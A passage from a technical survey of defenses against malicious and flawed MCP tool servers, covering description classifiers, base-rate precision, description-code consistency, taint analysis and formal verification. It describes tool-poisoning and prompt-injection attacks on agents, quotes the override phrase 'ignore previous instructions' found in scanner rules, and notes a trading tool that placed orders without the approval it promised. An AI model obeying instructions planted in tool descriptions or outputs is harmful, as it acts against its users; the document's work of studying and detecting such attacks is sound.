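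MCP-Guard had the best result against TSA, flagging 6.36 percent of the attack descriptions, which seems to be three out of 47. It may not have been distinguishing attacks from harmless text, because MCP-Guard with GPT-4o-mini flagged harmless descriptions about as often (6.4 percent) in its developers' own test, though the settings may have differed.

The results for the cruder attacks suggest that rules are still useful. All three hybrids, which include keyword rules, caught every description with the "IMPORTANT" tag, while the two prompted models missed between about a tenth and all of them. The hybrids did worse on ToolHijacker, missing nearly all of its descriptions, while LLM Detector caught around four in five. Attackers can easily avoid a keyword, but a keyword rule takes very little computation to run and still catches those who don't avoid it.

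Dai and colleagues also tried PromptLocate, a detector for prompt injection in general text. It flagged every harmless tool description, so they left it out of the comparison. They say this is because such detectors look for text that directs an agent to act, which ordinary tool descriptions also contain.

One TSA description presents a knowledge-graph tool as a reliable option for creating relations. An honest developer could have written the same thing, and if the handler does what it should, the description is just mild advertising. What makes the tool malicious is outside the description, so there may be no feature of the text that a better classifier could learn. The TSA results therefore shouldn't be read as a failure to spot poisoned text.

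TSA's optimization didn't use feedback from any of the five detectors. An attacker who has a copy of a detector can get that feedback by testing a description before publishing it. Any user can download munio's English classifier, for instance. A language model acting as a judge has an additional weakness, because the attacker writes the description it reads and could include an argument aimed at the judge.

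### What a score measures

A classifier's score measures how much a description resembles the malicious examples in the training data, compared with the harmless ones. This resemblance is useful evidence because attackers reuse what works. But a new kind of attack may score low only because the training data had no labeled example like it.

*Cross-Lingual Jailbreak Detection via Semantic Codebooks* (2026) tested embedding-based detectors for jailbreaks, which are prompts meant to make a model ignore its safety training. On more varied collections of unsafe prompts, AUC fell to roughly 0.60 to 0.70. AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen unsafe prompt scores higher than a randomly chosen safe one, so 0.5 is chance. Recall at low false positive rates also fell for every embedding model tested. Jailbreak prompts aren't tool descriptions, but munio's English model and MCP-Guard's classifier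 also rely on embeddings, so their test results may not hold on more varied inputs.

A score is also easy to misread as a probability. munio gives findings from its English classifier a confidence of 0.8 to 0.99, and a user who sees 0.97 might reasonably take it to mean a 97 percent chance that the tool is malicious. Suppose that this was true of descriptions mixed as in munio's training data, where about 2,100 were malicious and 6,000 harmless. In a registry where one description in 1,000 is malicious, the odds have to be adjusted for the different mix:

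$$\text{odds in registry} = \frac{0.97}{0.03} \times \frac{1/999}{2100/6000} \approx 0.09$$

That is a probability of about 8 percent. It is lower only because malicious descriptions are much rarer in the registry than in the training data.

When an SMT solver returns "unsatisfiable", the result covers every string within its model, and someone else can check the reasoning. A classifier's score of 0.01 for a tool description doesn't rule out any set of attacks. A language model's explanation is easier to read than a score, but a plausible explanation isn't a proof.

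### When attacks are rare

Suppose a registry contains 100,000 tool descriptions, 100 of them malicious, and a classifier has a recall of 99 percent and a false positive rate of 0.31 percent. Both rates are assumed, and both are good by the standards of published tests.

| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious | 99 | 1 | 100 |
| Harmless | about 310 | about 99,590 | 99,900 |
| Total | about 409 | about 99,591 | 100,000 |

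Precision is 99 out of 409, or about 24 percent, so about three in four warnings are wrong. If only 10 of the 100,000 descriptions were malicious, the same classifier's precision would fall to about 3 percent.

Whether 24 percent is good enough depends on what happens to the flagged tools. For a registry with human reviewers, the classifier has reduced 100,000 descriptions to 409 and kept all but one of the attacks, which is an excellent result. If the scanner blocks tools automatically, it also blocks 310 harmless ones. Someone whose agent has 50 harmless tools has about a one in seven chance of seeing at least one false warning, if errors on different tools are independent. After a few false warnings, people tend to click through later ones.

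For nine in ten warnings to be correct, the classifier could raise only 11 false alarms, a false positive rate of about 0.011 percent. Measuring a rate that low requires tens of thousands of harmless descriptions, but Mattsson and colleagues used 94 in their test and Xing and colleagues used 621.

The same calculation reverses the ranking in MCP-Guard's test. On this registry, the full filter with GPT-4o-mini would find nearly all 100 attacks but raise about 6,400 false alarms, for a precision of 1.5 percent. MCP-Scan would find 86 attacks and raise about 160 false alarms, for a precision of 35 percent. The 35 percent figure is based on a single false alarm in the test, so it could easily be off severalfold. Still, when attacks are rare, a few points of recall matter much less than the false positive rate.

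Nobody knows how common poisoned descriptions are. The researcher Christopher Lusk looked for them in March 2026 with a scanner called WAINGRO, and northecho's *The MCP Threat Model Has a Blind Spot. 1,139 Servers Prove It* (2026) reports the results. Lusk gathered 1,595 servers from a public list, the npm registry and GitHub, and managed to scan 1,139 of them. Two rules for poisoned descriptions and schemas flagged seven servers, but manual review found no real attack in any of the seven.

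Two of the seven were security tools whose own rule descriptions contained the phrase "ignore previous instructions". One was a test case for a proxy's defenses. Another server used injection-style text to keep its own model's context clean, and one parameter description said only "Pass chat history". Such mistakes are expected when a scanner searches a large population for something very rare, because nearly everything it finds that resembles an attack is not one.

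northecho concludes that tool poisoning isn't present "at ecosystem scale", at least not yet. The scan is real evidence that it is uncommon, but it used pattern rules, which can miss most attacks in unfamiliar words. If WAINGRO's rules had found every poisoned server, zero out of 1,139 would suggest a true share below about 0.3 percent. If they found only one in five, roughly what Cisco's rules managed in Mattsson and colleagues' test, the share could be as high as 1.3 percent. The scan also covered published servers at one moment. It would miss a server that turned malicious later, or one that an attacker sent directly to a chosen victim.

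### Judges that read the code

Handlers A and B share one tool list, so a classifier must give `read_note` the same score for both. That score would probably be low, which is correct for B but misses the flaw in A. A language model whose output is partly random, as it is for MCP-Guard's judge, might by chance label one server safe and the other unsafe, and a second run could reverse the labels.

A judge that also reads the handler could notice that the description mentions only notes from one folder, while handler A opens whatever path it receives. Cisco added this kind of comparison to its MCP Scanner. The problems Cisco lists include tools described as "safe" or "sanitized" that lack the protections, and tools that look clean but call a helper function that does the malicious work.

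Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Description-Code Inconsistency in Real-world MCP Servers*, measured how often tools' descriptions and code disagree. (They are a different team from the one behind SpellSmith.) Their program, DCIChecker, collects a tool's description and its code, starting at the handler and following calls to other functions in the same project up to three levels deep. It also lists calls to sensitive operations, such as web requests, with their arguments when it can determine them. From this material, Claude Sonnet 4.5 judges whether the description and the code match and, if not, which of seven kinds of mismatch applies.

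One prompt has the model check whether the description is consistent with the code, and another has it check whether the two are inconsistent. These questions are logically the same. If the answers conflict, a third prompt gives the model both arguments and has it decide. The table shows the results for 400 real tools that the researchers had labeled by hand.

| Question | Mismatches found (of 197) | Consistent tools flagged (of 203) |
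|---|---|---|
| Is the description consistent? | 93 | 4 |
| Is the description inconsistent? | 197 | 53 |
| Both, with a third prompt to settle disagreements | 192 | 8 |

Changing only the prompt's wording moved recall from 47 to 100 percent with the same model and code. The model tended to agree with whichever answer the question suggested. A verdict is therefore hard to interpret when the scanner doesn't publish its prompt, and recall measured with one prompt doesn't carry over to another.

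The combined method has a recall of 97 percent in this test, but that figure is too high for servers in general. The test used 200 tools that DCIChecker had flagged and 200 that it had passed, although it passed about eight times as many tools as it flagged in the full scan. Five of the 200 passed tools had a mismatch. If that rate holds for the other passed tools, DCIChecker missed close to 380 mismatches and its real recall is about 83 percent. Because this estimate is based on only five cases, anything from about 68 to 94 percent is plausible.

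In the full scan, Shi, Zhang and colleagues examined 19,200 tools from 2,214 Python servers. DCIChecker flagged 1,907 tools, or 9.93 percent, and 35 percent of servers had at least one. Sixty percent of the problems came from 183 servers. The most common problem, about a third of the total, was a description that overstated what the code could do.

Many of these mismatches are not security flaws. One tool promised a weather forecast and looked up exchange rates instead. Others are serious:

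- A tool that "echoes a message" also returned a secret key from the server's settings.
- A tool for converting a "local" PDF file uploaded it to an outside service.
- A trading tool promised to ask for the user's approval, then placed the order without asking.

No classifier could find these mismatches from the descriptions, because each description is ordinary. Among code scanners, Semgrep flagged only 5 of the 197 mismatches and Bandit only 34. This isn't surprising, since a web request or a placed order is wrong only when it doesn't match the tool's description.

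However, a consistency check can miss a dangerous tool if its description is accurate. If handler A's developer changed the description to "Read any file on this computer", the mismatch would disappear, but the tool would be just as dangerous to anyone who installed it without reading the description. Shi, Zhang and colleagues say they don't try to detect general vulnerabilities.

### Trend Micro's sweep of 19,000 repositories

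*Hunt Them All*, by Alfredo Oliveira and David Fiser of the security company Trend Micro, describes a search for general vulnerabilities in more than 19,000 public repositories of MCP servers. An agent based on Google's language model Gemini read the source code and reported everything it classified as a flaw. The researchers then filtered the reports in several rounds.

| Step | Findings left |
|---|---|
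| Gemini agent searches the code | 17,558 |
| Gemini reviews the findings critically | just over 15,000 |
| Researchers draw a random sample | 2,287 |
| Agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 checks the sample | 438 |
| Researchers review the remaining findings by hand | 93 |

The second round used the same model as the first, with a new prompt telling it to remove hallucinations and unproven cases. It removed less than 15 percent of the findings. A different model, also with access to the code, then rejected more than 80 percent of the sample. The prompts changed too, so the change of model may not explain the whole difference, but asking a model to review its own findings clearly wasn't enough here.

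The researchers manually reviewed the 438 findings that remained after both models and judged 93 to be exploitable, a precision of 21 percent. Measured against the sample of 2,287, that is 4.1 percent. SQL injection was the most common type, followed by running an attacker's commands and path traversal. Manual review is weaker evidence than reproducing each attack on a running server.

In 56 percent of the 438 rejected findings, the agent had ignored the context of the code. For instance, it reported that SQL injection would let callers change a database that the server already allowed them to change. Another 17 percent reported missing authentication, which the researchers had explicitly told the agent to leave out. About 5 percent described real flaws that an attacker was very unlikely to exploit.

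Some of the context-related rejections depend on who the attacker is assumed to be. Oliveira and Fiser generally rejected flaws in servers that run on the user's own machine, reasoning that anyone who can talk to such a server directly can already do more damage in other ways. But they also describe an attacker who takes over the connection between an agent and its language model, then exploits a local server through the agent. Some of the rejected findings would matter against that attacker. Prompt injection could give a less capable attacker a similar route, since the agent, not the attacker, calls the server.

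From these results the researchers estimate that the repositories contain between 600 and 1,650 exploitable vulnerabilities, most likely about 770. They get the 770 by applying 4.1 percent to 19,000 repositories, but the 4.1 percent is a share of findings, not of repositories. Applying it to the roughly 15,000 findings they sampled from gives about 610 vulnerabilities. The number of vulnerable repositories would be lower still, because one repository can have several flaws.

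The true total could also be much higher. Nobody checked the 1,849 findings that the Claude agent rejected. For the top of their range, the researchers assumed that it caught at least 60 percent of the real flaws, but they didn't measure this. Their estimate also leaves out any flaws that the Gemini agent never reported. The 4.1 percent therefore measures how often this agent's reports were right after its own review, and can't be used to estimate how often a server with no report is safe.

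## Data-flow analysis: can an agent's input reach a dangerous operation?

Taint analysis follows an argument such as `path` through the server's code. Unlike a pattern rule, it can distinguish handler A from handler B based on B's check, provided that it recognizes the check.

### Following a value through the code

Taint analysis starts from lists of sources, sinks and sanitizers. Sources are where untrusted data enters the program, here a tool's arguments. Sinks are operations that untrusted data could make dangerous, such as `open`. Sanitizers are checks or conversions that make the data harmless before it reaches a sink.

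The analyser then turns the program into a graph. Each node is a value at one place in the code, and an arrow runs from one node to another if the first value can affect the second. *Unsafe by Flow* (Hou, Zhao and Wang, 2026) gives the rules that its analyser, MCP-BiFlow, uses to draw the arrows. An assignment carries data from the value on the right to the variable on the left. A function call carries it from each argument to the matching parameter, and a return statement carries it back to the caller. If the program stores untrusted data in an object, the data is still untrusted when the program reads it out.

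Looking for a flaw now means looking for a route through the graph. If $S$ is the set of sources, $K$ the set of sinks and $Z$ the set of nodes that a sanitizer has made safe, the analyser warns when

$$\exists\, s \in S,\; k \in K:\quad s \rightarrow v_1 \rightarrow \dots \rightarrow v_n \rightarrow k \quad \text{with no } v_i \in Z.$$

In handler A, `path` flows into `os.path.join`, and the result flows into `open`. Splitting the line in two or renaming the variables doesn't change this flow.

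Handler B also has a route from `path` through `os.path.join` and `os.path.realpath` to `real` and then `open`. B's check stops the function if the path leads outside the notes folder, but it doesn't change the value. To give B a clean result, the analyser has to recognize the `commonpath` comparison as a folder check and determine that `open(real)` runs only when the comparison succeeds. It can then mark `real` as safe on that line, which leaves no unsafe route to `open`.

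The next table shows the results of applying three sanitizer models to the five versions of `read_note` from the discussion of pattern rules, and to a sixth that calls `realpath` but omits B's check. The results are for a list of sinks assumed to cover `pathlib`.

| Version of `read_note` | Flawed? | No sanitizers | B's check makes the checked value safe | Any call to `realpath` makes a value safe |
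|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handler A | yes | warns | warns | warns |
| Handler A, with the join and `open` on separate lines | yes | warns | warns | warns |
| Handler A, with `pathlib` | yes | warns | warns | warns |
| Handler B | no | warns | silent | silent |
| Handler B, with the last line of A | no | warns | warns | warns |
| Handler B, without its check | yes | warns | warns | silent |

Without a sanitizer model, the analyser wrongly flags both safe versions. The overly permissive model in the last column misses a real flaw. `realpath` resolves `/srv/notes/../../etc/passwd` to `/etc/passwd`, which is still outside the folder.

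The accurate model also makes one mistake, on the fifth version, where the code checks `real` and then opens a path joined again from `path`. Both lead to the same file, but the check covers one node and the data reaches `open` through another.

MCP-BiFlow drops a file warning if the code first resolves the path and then checks that the result is inside the allowed folder. An analyser also has to examine how that check works. One that accepted any comparison with the folder's name would have missed the flaw in the old prefix check in MCP's Filesystem server, which also allowed access to neighboring folders whose names began with the allowed folder's name.

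A check can also protect against one danger but not another. Hou and colleagues found that mcp-server-text-editor requires an absolute path, then inserts it into a shell command that lists a directory. An absolute path can still contain characters that the shell interprets, so an analysis that treated this check as a sanitizer would miss a command injection.

The arrows can also be wrong. `os.path.join` is a library function, and many analysers don't trace data through library code, so someone has to record that its result depends on its arguments. Without that record, the route through handler A stops before `open`, and the analyser doesn't flag the handler.

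In practice, mistakes about what a caller controls may cause more false alarms than missed sanitizers do. Hou and colleagues ran MCP-BiFlow on 15,452 repositories and got 549 groups of related warnings. Reviewers rejected 216 of these in a first pass. In 122 of the rejected groups, user input didn't control where a request went, and in another 53 the target was fixed or came from the configuration. A local check had made a shell command safe in only 21.

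A stricter final review confirmed 118 flaws in 87 servers. Of these, 111 allowed code execution, 5 involved database queries and 2 were SSRF. Hou and colleagues caution against reading 118 out of 549 as the analyser's precision, because the reviewers applied conservative standards for disclosure. The lack of confirmed path traversal flaws is also weak evidence that flaws like handler A's are rare.

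### Which functions can an agent call?

A parameter is a source only if an outsider can supply its value. Web applications usually declare which functions handle outside requests in a few standard ways, but tool servers vary much more. Hou and colleagues examined 200 tool servers by hand.

| How the server exposes its tools | Python (of 100) | JavaScript or TypeScript (of 100) |
|---|---|---|
| Declares each tool directly | 54 | 30 |
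| Calls a separate registration function | 1 | 14 |
| Routes all tool calls through a general handler | 13 | 44 |
| Another method, a mixture or no recognized pattern | 32 | 12 |

*Understanding the Hierarchical Structure and Functional Landscape of the Model Context Protocol* (2026) counts 56 declaration and registration patterns across seven languages. If an analyser doesn't recognize the pattern a server uses, it treats `read_note` as an internal function, doesn't mark `path` as a source, and passes handler A. When Hou and colleagues switched off the part of MCP-BiFlow that finds tools, it recovered only 287 of 424 confirmed warnings.

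Analysis is also harder when a server uses a general handler, a single function that receives every call and uses the tool's name to decide which code to run. An analyser that treats the whole function as one tool can attribute `read_note`'s flaw to a harmless tool in the same function. *Give Them an Inch and They Will Take a Mile* (2026), a study of how servers identify their callers, therefore defines a tool's entry as the point where the code to run for a call is settled. MCP-BiFlow similarly follows only the branch for the tool being analysed.

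The system in *Agent Smith in Action* uses a language model to propose which function implements each tool. It accepts a proposal only if checks against the source code confirm the link. It excludes tools it cannot match, so a tool with no findings may never have been analysed.

These difficulties help explain why ready-made analysers do poorly on tool servers. Hou and colleagues tested five analysers on 32 known flaws. CodeQL, GitHub's program for searching code with database-like queries, found 1. It can trace data through many functions, but its default queries don't treat tool arguments as sources. Semgrep found 8, the commercial analyser Snyk Code 10, Ant Group's MCPScan 11 and MCP-BiFlow 30. The test contained no harmless servers, so warning too readily didn't lower an analyser's score.

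Content fetched from outside the server can also be a source. The server search-solodit-mcp retrieves vulnerability reports from a website and runs part of the response as code, so an attacker who controls that content can exploit the server without controlling the tool's arguments. MCP-BiFlow therefore treats outside content as a source. It also traces that content into the tool's answer, because planted instructions can reach the model that way.

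By that definition, both handlers of `read_note` contain a flow from a file to the model. The tool is meant to return the file's text, so the warning would be correct but would not identify anything to fix. When the model passes data from one tool to another, that flow does not appear in the code.

### VIPER-MCP: from a route to a working attack

*VIPER-MCP* (Sun, Kang and colleagues, 2026) uses CodeQL queries written for tool servers to find command injection, SSRF and path traversal in Python, JavaScript and TypeScript. (This is a different team from the one that tested MCP's SDKs.) It excludes tools whose purpose is to perform the dangerous operation, such as a tool that runs any shell command, which avoids many of the disputes over capabilities that arise with pattern rules.

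The static analysis has two passes. The first is an ordinary taint search from tool arguments to a list of 93 sink functions for JavaScript and TypeScript and 274 for Python. Each type of flaw has its own sanitizers. A warning from this pass includes the file, line and data-flow path, but not the tool that an agent would have to call.

The second pass uses "anchor queries" to find the tool. It lists every function in the program and picks the smallest one that encloses the warning's source. It also repeats the taint search in a form that records function names, then matches the two sets of results. The repeated search uses the same taint settings, so it would reproduce any mistake in the sanitizer model, although Sun, Kang and colleagues describe this step as independent confirmation of the flow.

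VIPER-MCP then runs the server and tries to confirm the flaw through an agent. A language model writes ordinary-looking requests meant to make the agent call the suspect tool with a harmful argument, and monitoring code around the sinks records what reaches them. The system rewords the request if the agent chooses the wrong tool, or changes the harmful value if the agent chooses the right tool but the value doesn't reach the sink, and then tries again.

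A caller's value reaching a sink is weaker evidence of a flaw than a harmful effect. In handler B, even a harmless request for `shopping.txt` passes the caller's value to `open`. VIPER-MCP can count attacker-controlled data at the sink as a hit, because a missing file or program in the test environment might block the final effect. For the large scan, however, the team counted only flaws with an observable effect.

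That scan covered 39,884 public repositories and confirmed 106 previously unknown flaws. When the paper appeared, 67 of them had CVE numbers. One flaw was in bytebot, a popular program that lets an agent operate a desktop. Its file-writing tool put the destination path into a shell command that ran with administrator rights inside a container. Another was in lanhu-mcp, where a tool took a project number from a web address and added it to a file path without checking that it was a number.

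The team also compared VIPER-MCP with two other scanners on 130 flawed and 130 harmless servers. One, MCPSafetyScanner, uses several language-model agents to probe a running server. The other, Cisco's scanner, used GPT-5.4 as a judge.

| Scanner | Harmless servers flagged | Flawed servers missed |
|---|---|---|
| MCPSafetyScanner | 56 (43.1%) | 83 (63.8%) |
| Cisco's MCP Scanner | 32 (24.6%) | 95 (73.1%) |
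| VIPER-MCP | 0 (0%) | 10 (7.7%) |

The gap between VIPER-MCP and Cisco's scanner is weak evidence about how best to analyse code, because Cisco's judge worked from tool descriptions and server metadata, not code. It flagged harmless tools because their descriptions mentioned powerful functions.

The 7.7 percent miss rate is probably too low as well, because VIPER-MCP itself had discovered the flaws in 67 of the 130 vulnerable servers. The other 63 came from public CVE records. Sun, Kang and colleagues attribute the ten misses to types of flaw that the system doesn't cover, such as SQL injection, so all ten were presumably among those 63. If so, VIPER-MCP missed about 16 percent of the servers whose flaws other people had found.

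### What the static analysis contributes

The count of zero false alarms is for the whole system, including the confirmation stage. If the taint search flagged handler B because it didn't recognize the folder check, the confirmation stage would find no request that got a file from outside the folder, and VIPER-MCP would drop the warning. Sun, Kang and colleagues don't report how many of the 130 harmless servers the static analysis flagged on its own, so its false positive rate is unknown.

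The same caution applies to the team's ablation test, in which it removed or simplified one part of the system at a time.

| Version of VIPER-MCP | Flawed servers confirmed (of 130) | Missed |
|---|---|---|
| Full system | 120 | 7.7% |
| No anchor queries | 85 | 34.6% |
| Random choice of which request to revise | 77 | 40.8% |
| One general method for revising requests | 86 | 33.8% |

Removing the anchor queries doesn't change which routes the first taint search finds. The loss of 35 servers shows how much the confirmation stage benefits from knowing which tool to target, but not how many flaws a developer would miss by reading the unconfirmed warnings.

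The results also depend on which language models are used. In another experiment, the team tried 25 combinations of five models on the same 130 flawed servers. The number of servers confirmed as flawed ranged from 0 to 88, although the static analysis stayed the same. Claude Haiku 4.5 did worst when it had to both write and assess the requests, because it refused to produce attack material.

A failed confirmation is poor evidence that a server is safe. During the tests, agents often replaced a suspicious argument with a normal one before calling the tool, but the flaw remained in the handler. VIPER-MCP also cannot confirm flaws in a server that needs an unavailable outside service to start.

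The static analysis took an average of 83 seconds per server, while the full process took about 15 minutes. A registry could reasonably run the analysis on every submission and run the confirmation step only on servers with warnings. People would then need to review the warnings that the system failed to confirm, since some would be real flaws.

### MCP-in-SoS: many findings, no measured precision

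*MCP-in-SoS* (Kumar, Srikanteswara and colleagues, 2026) relies on scanner findings without a confirmation stage. The team used CodeQL and Joern to analyse 222 Python servers, each with more than 100 GitHub stars. Joern builds a single graph of a program's syntax, the order in which its statements can run and the dependencies between its values. The team also ran Cisco's scanner on some of the servers.

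Claude Sonnet 4.5 drafted 54 Joern queries for common types of weakness. The team tested and revised each query until it ran without errors and gave stable results, but this doesn't establish that the queries pick out the right code.

The scanners found at least one weakness in 191 servers, or 86.0 percent. They reported 15,962 findings in 51 classes. Missing authorization accounted for 30.4 percent, exposure of sensitive information for 15.9 percent and missing authentication for 15.3 percent. Path traversal appeared in 82 repositories.

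Kumar and colleagues do not report precision, so the share of servers with an exploitable flaw could be far lower than 86 percent. Missing authorization is especially hard to judge from a server's code, because another program in front of the server may control access, and a server reachable only from its owner's computer may not need a separate login.

The team ranked the weaknesses with values from MITRE's public catalogues:

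$$\text{risk} = \underbrace{L_{\text{attack}} \times L_{\text{exploit}} \times M}_{\text{likelihood}} \times \underbrace{T \times C}_{\text{impact}}$$

The two $L$ terms rate how likely an attack and an exploit are, and $M$ counts the stages of development at which someone could introduce the weakness. $T$ is the typical severity, and $C$ counts the kinds of consequence. Because these values describe a whole class of weakness, a correct path traversal warning about handler A and a false one about handler B would receive the same score. It's also unclear why a mistake should be more dangerous because programmers can make it at more stages of development.

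Kumar and colleagues set the lowest score in their sample to 0 and the highest to 100, then divided that range into five equal bands. Nearly 66 percent of the 191 servers fell into the "High" or "Very High" risk bands. Because the bands only compare servers within the sample, this result doesn't establish that two-thirds of them are dangerous by any outside standard. The team also acknowledges that scores based on the catalogues may differ from the actual risk.

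### Malicious code may have no suspicious route

The taint searches described so far look for places where an attacker could misuse an honestly written server, but a malicious author can do harm without one. Suppose someone adds code to handler B that reads the user's private key and sends it to a fixed address. Neither the key's location nor the address depends on `path`, so a search from the tool's arguments finds no route. B's folder check still works, but it doesn't apply to the added code.

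An analyst could add private files to the sources and network requests to the sinks. The analysis would then detect the theft, but it would also flag a legitimate backup tool. Other attacks, such as deleting a file at a hard-coded path or tying up the processor, may involve no flow of data from a source.

*MalTool* (Hu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) tested scanners on deliberately malicious code. It used language models to write 100 tools for each of 13 harmful behaviors, including credential theft, file deletion and file encryption, and kept only tools whose harmful effect could be reproduced in a controlled environment. It also inserted malicious code into 5,727 real tools to create what it calls Trojans, and used another 4,846 real tools from 1,147 repositories as harmless examples.

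The six scanners included VirusTotal, which combines many antivirus programs; Bandit, which applies fixed rules to Python code; and Tencent's AI-Infra-Guard, which scans MCP servers and runs other security tests on AI systems. *MCPGuard* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025), which is unrelated to the SDK study of the same name, recommends AI-Infra-Guard. The paper is a survey of threats and defenses and reports no tests of its own, although its subtitle refers to automatic detection of vulnerabilities.

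The table gives each scanner's average miss rate across the 13 behaviors and the overall share of harmless repositories it flagged, both calculated from the rates published by Hu and colleagues.

| Scanner | Standalone malicious tools missed | Trojans missed | Harmless repositories flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| VirusTotal | 100% | 99.7% | 0% |
| Semgrep, with rules for malicious code | 99% | 57% | 17% |
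| Ant Group's MCPScan | 85% | 63% | 36% |
| Cisco's MCP Scanner | 70% | 63% | 0.6% |
| Tencent's AI-Infra-Guard | 59% | 63% | 38% |
| Bandit | 41% | 14% | 63% |
| A warning from any of the six | 26% | 8% | 66% |

Hu and colleagues didn't test CodeQL or a taint analyser built for tool servers, so these figures don't measure how VIPER-MCP or MCP-BiFlow would perform. Their design is the reason to expect that they would do badly. Hou and colleagues, for example, explicitly assume that the server's author is honest.

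Much of Bandit's low miss rate on Trojans probably comes from warnings about the harmless part of their code. Bandit flagged 63 percent of harmless repositories and 59 percent of standalone malicious tools. If it flagged a Trojan's original code and its malicious addition independently at those rates, it would miss about 15 percent of Trojans, close to the measured 14 percent.

Cisco's scanner flagged less than 1 percent of harmless repositories in this test, compared with 24.6 percent of harmless servers in VIPER-MCP's test. The samples and settings differed, and the scanner's false positive rate is hard to interpret without knowing both. Its recall also depended heavily on what the tool did. Among the standalone tools, it missed at most 7 percent of those that sent data to a remote address, misused credentials or downloaded a program, but it missed every tool that tied up the processor,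 perhaps because a long calculation looks much like ordinary work.

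## Formal verification of server code and agent sessions

Formal verification means proving that every behavior in a stated model has a stated property. For handler B, the proof can cover every path a caller might send, provided the real program, its libraries and the file system behave as the model assumes.

A program verifier such as Dafny turns this task into queries for an SMT solver. The programmer writes the property next to the code, in this case that `read_note` opens only files inside the notes folder. For each path through the code, the solver searches for values that break the property.

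Handler B has two routes. If the folder check fails, the handler raises an error and opens nothing. If the check succeeds, it opens `real`, so a violation would have to satisfy

$$\text{commonpath}(\text{root}, \text{real}) = \text{root} \;\wedge\; \text{real is outside root}.$$

Because `commonpath` is a library function, the programmer also has to supply a contract stating what the function guarantees. If the contract says that this result occurs only when `real` is inside `root`, the formula is unsatisfiable and the proof succeeds. Handler A has no check, so any joined path that leads outside the folder is a violation, and `../../etc/passwd` produces one.

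The proof is worthless if the contract is false. For example, someone could write the same contract for the flawed prefix test in MCP's old Filesystem server and "prove" the test correct.

Reservoir, an index of packages for the proof system Lean, describes a similar proof for Hono, a JavaScript web framework. A web address can contain `../` encoded as `%2e%2e%2f`, so a server that checks a path before decoding it can miss an attack. The Dafny proof covers decoding and checking together and would fail if a programmer swapped the two steps.

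### The language model stays outside the proof

A verifier can reason about handler B because each line has a defined meaning. A language model's behavior comes from billions of learned numbers, and nobody has defined "never obeys a planted instruction" precisely enough to prove it. Gaire and colleagues argue that researchers can't verify a model the way they verify code and should instead verify an envelope around it.

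The usual approach is to treat the model as an adversary that may request any tool, with any arguments, at any time. A proof that the surrounding software prevents a certain harm then holds even if an attacker has taken full control of the model through prompt injection. But because the proof can't rely on the model's good judgment, the software has to refuse every call that its rules don't allow, including some that the user wanted.

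### Metere's proposal for agent skills

*Methods for Formal Verification of Agent Skills* (Metere, 2026) applies this approach to skills, which are similar to tool servers. A skill consists of written instructions for an agent, often with scripts to run. In Metere's system, it also has a signed manifest that declares its capabilities, such as reading files or contacting the network. The runtime, the program that runs the agent, normally requires a person to approve irreversible actions. Once a skill reaches the highest level of verification, the runtime no longer requires approval for actions declared in the manifest, so a skill wrongly given that level could take irreversible actions without a person's approval.

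The property to prove is capability containment. If $D$ is the set of declared capabilities and $\text{caps}(\tau)$ is the set that appears in a session $\tau$, containment means

$$\text{caps}(\tau) \subseteq D \quad \text{for every session } \tau \text{ that the runtime admits.}$$

A skill that declares only file reading breaks containment if its script contacts a web server. Declaring more than the skill uses is allowed.

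Metere analyses the scripts using abstract interpretation, which Patrick and Radhia Cousot introduced in 1977. The analyser runs the program on summaries of values, such as "any text" or "a path inside this folder". The table shows how this could work for the two handlers.

| Step | Handler A | Handler B |
|---|---|---|
| `path` arrives | any text | any text |
| Join with the folder | any path | any path |
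| Folder check | none | only paths inside `/srv/notes` continue |
| Effect of `open` | reads any file | reads a file inside `/srv/notes` |

The summary of a loop could keep changing forever, so after a few rounds the analyser replaces it with a broader one, such as "any path below this folder". If the analyser can't summarize some code, it treats any effect as possible. The method is therefore sound, but it can raise false alarms. For example, an analyser with no rule for `commonpath` would flag handler B.

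The method has already worked on safety-critical aircraft software, where the analyser Astrée has proved the absence of run-time errors (Bhardwaj, 2026, *Formal Analysis and Supply Chain Security for Agentic AI Skills*).

Metere's example is a skill that summarizes web pages. Its manifest declares that it fetches pages from one domain and reads from a cache folder. The analysis shows that the script also writes to the cache, so the operator has to declare the write access or change the script. Such mismatches are easy to miss in a manual review, especially when a script changes after someone writes the manifest.

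The next part of the proposal covers the calls that the model requests. An ordinary type might say that a value is a whole number. A refinement type adds a condition, such as "from 0 to 255", and the type checker rejects any program that might violate it. Metere gives the function that carries out tool calls this type:

$$\text{dispatch} : \{\, e : \text{Call} \mid \text{cap}(e) \in D \,\} \rightarrow \text{Result}$$

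If every call has to go through `dispatch`, no undeclared call can reach the functions behind it. But the model makes its calls after the type checker has finished, so the runtime still has to inspect each one. The type can only guarantee that the programmers didn't forget the inspection. Metere advises against pairing the type-level guarantee with a run-time check that duplicates it. If programmers took this literally and dropped the run-time check, nothing would stop an undeclared call from the model.

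### Searching every session up to a limit

The last method is bounded model checking, which looks for violations in all sessions up to a certain length. Metere uses it to check that every change to the outside world matches an approved call in the runtime's audit log, and that every approved call in the log matches a change.

With 10 declared capabilities, each step of a session has 11 possibilities, because the model may also request something undeclared. The number of eight-step traces is

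$$(10 + 1)^8 = 11^8 = 214{,}358{,}881.$$

A computer can go through 214 million traces one by one. A ninth step raises the number to almost 2.4 billion, and at 100 steps the number has 105 digits. An SMT solver can sometimes handle longer sessions because it reasons about all traces in one formula. If it returns "unsatisfiable" for a limit of 100, no session of up to 100 steps in the model violates the property, though a longer one might.

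For longer sessions, Metere relies on the runtime to compare the log with the actual changes at regular intervals. This can detect a violation, but it can't recover a private key that has already been sent to an attacker. Metere also lists problems that the methods don't cover, regardless of session length: the model may reveal secrets in an ordinary message, the outside world may change between approval and action, and someone may pressure a person into approving a harmful call.

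The traces in this count record only the type of capability. A call that reads `shopping.txt` and a call that reads a private key both appear as "read a file", so the search can't detect the flaw in handler A.

The argument that combines the three methods also has a gap. Metere's definition of containment counts every capability that appears in a session, including those in calls the runtime refuses. If a prompt-injected model requests an undeclared payment, `dispatch` blocks it, but the request has already broken containment as defined. The argument shows only that undeclared calls don't take effect. Defining containment by completed actions would fix this.

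### Can an analyser compute what a script does?

Metere assumes that the set of a script's possible effects is finite and computable for mainstream scripting languages, and that existing analysers already produce it. By Rice's theorem, no analyser can compute the exact set for every program. An overestimate is always possible, but dynamic features can make it too broad to be useful. Consider these two lines of Python:

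```python
name = settings["action"]
getattr(os, name)(path)
```

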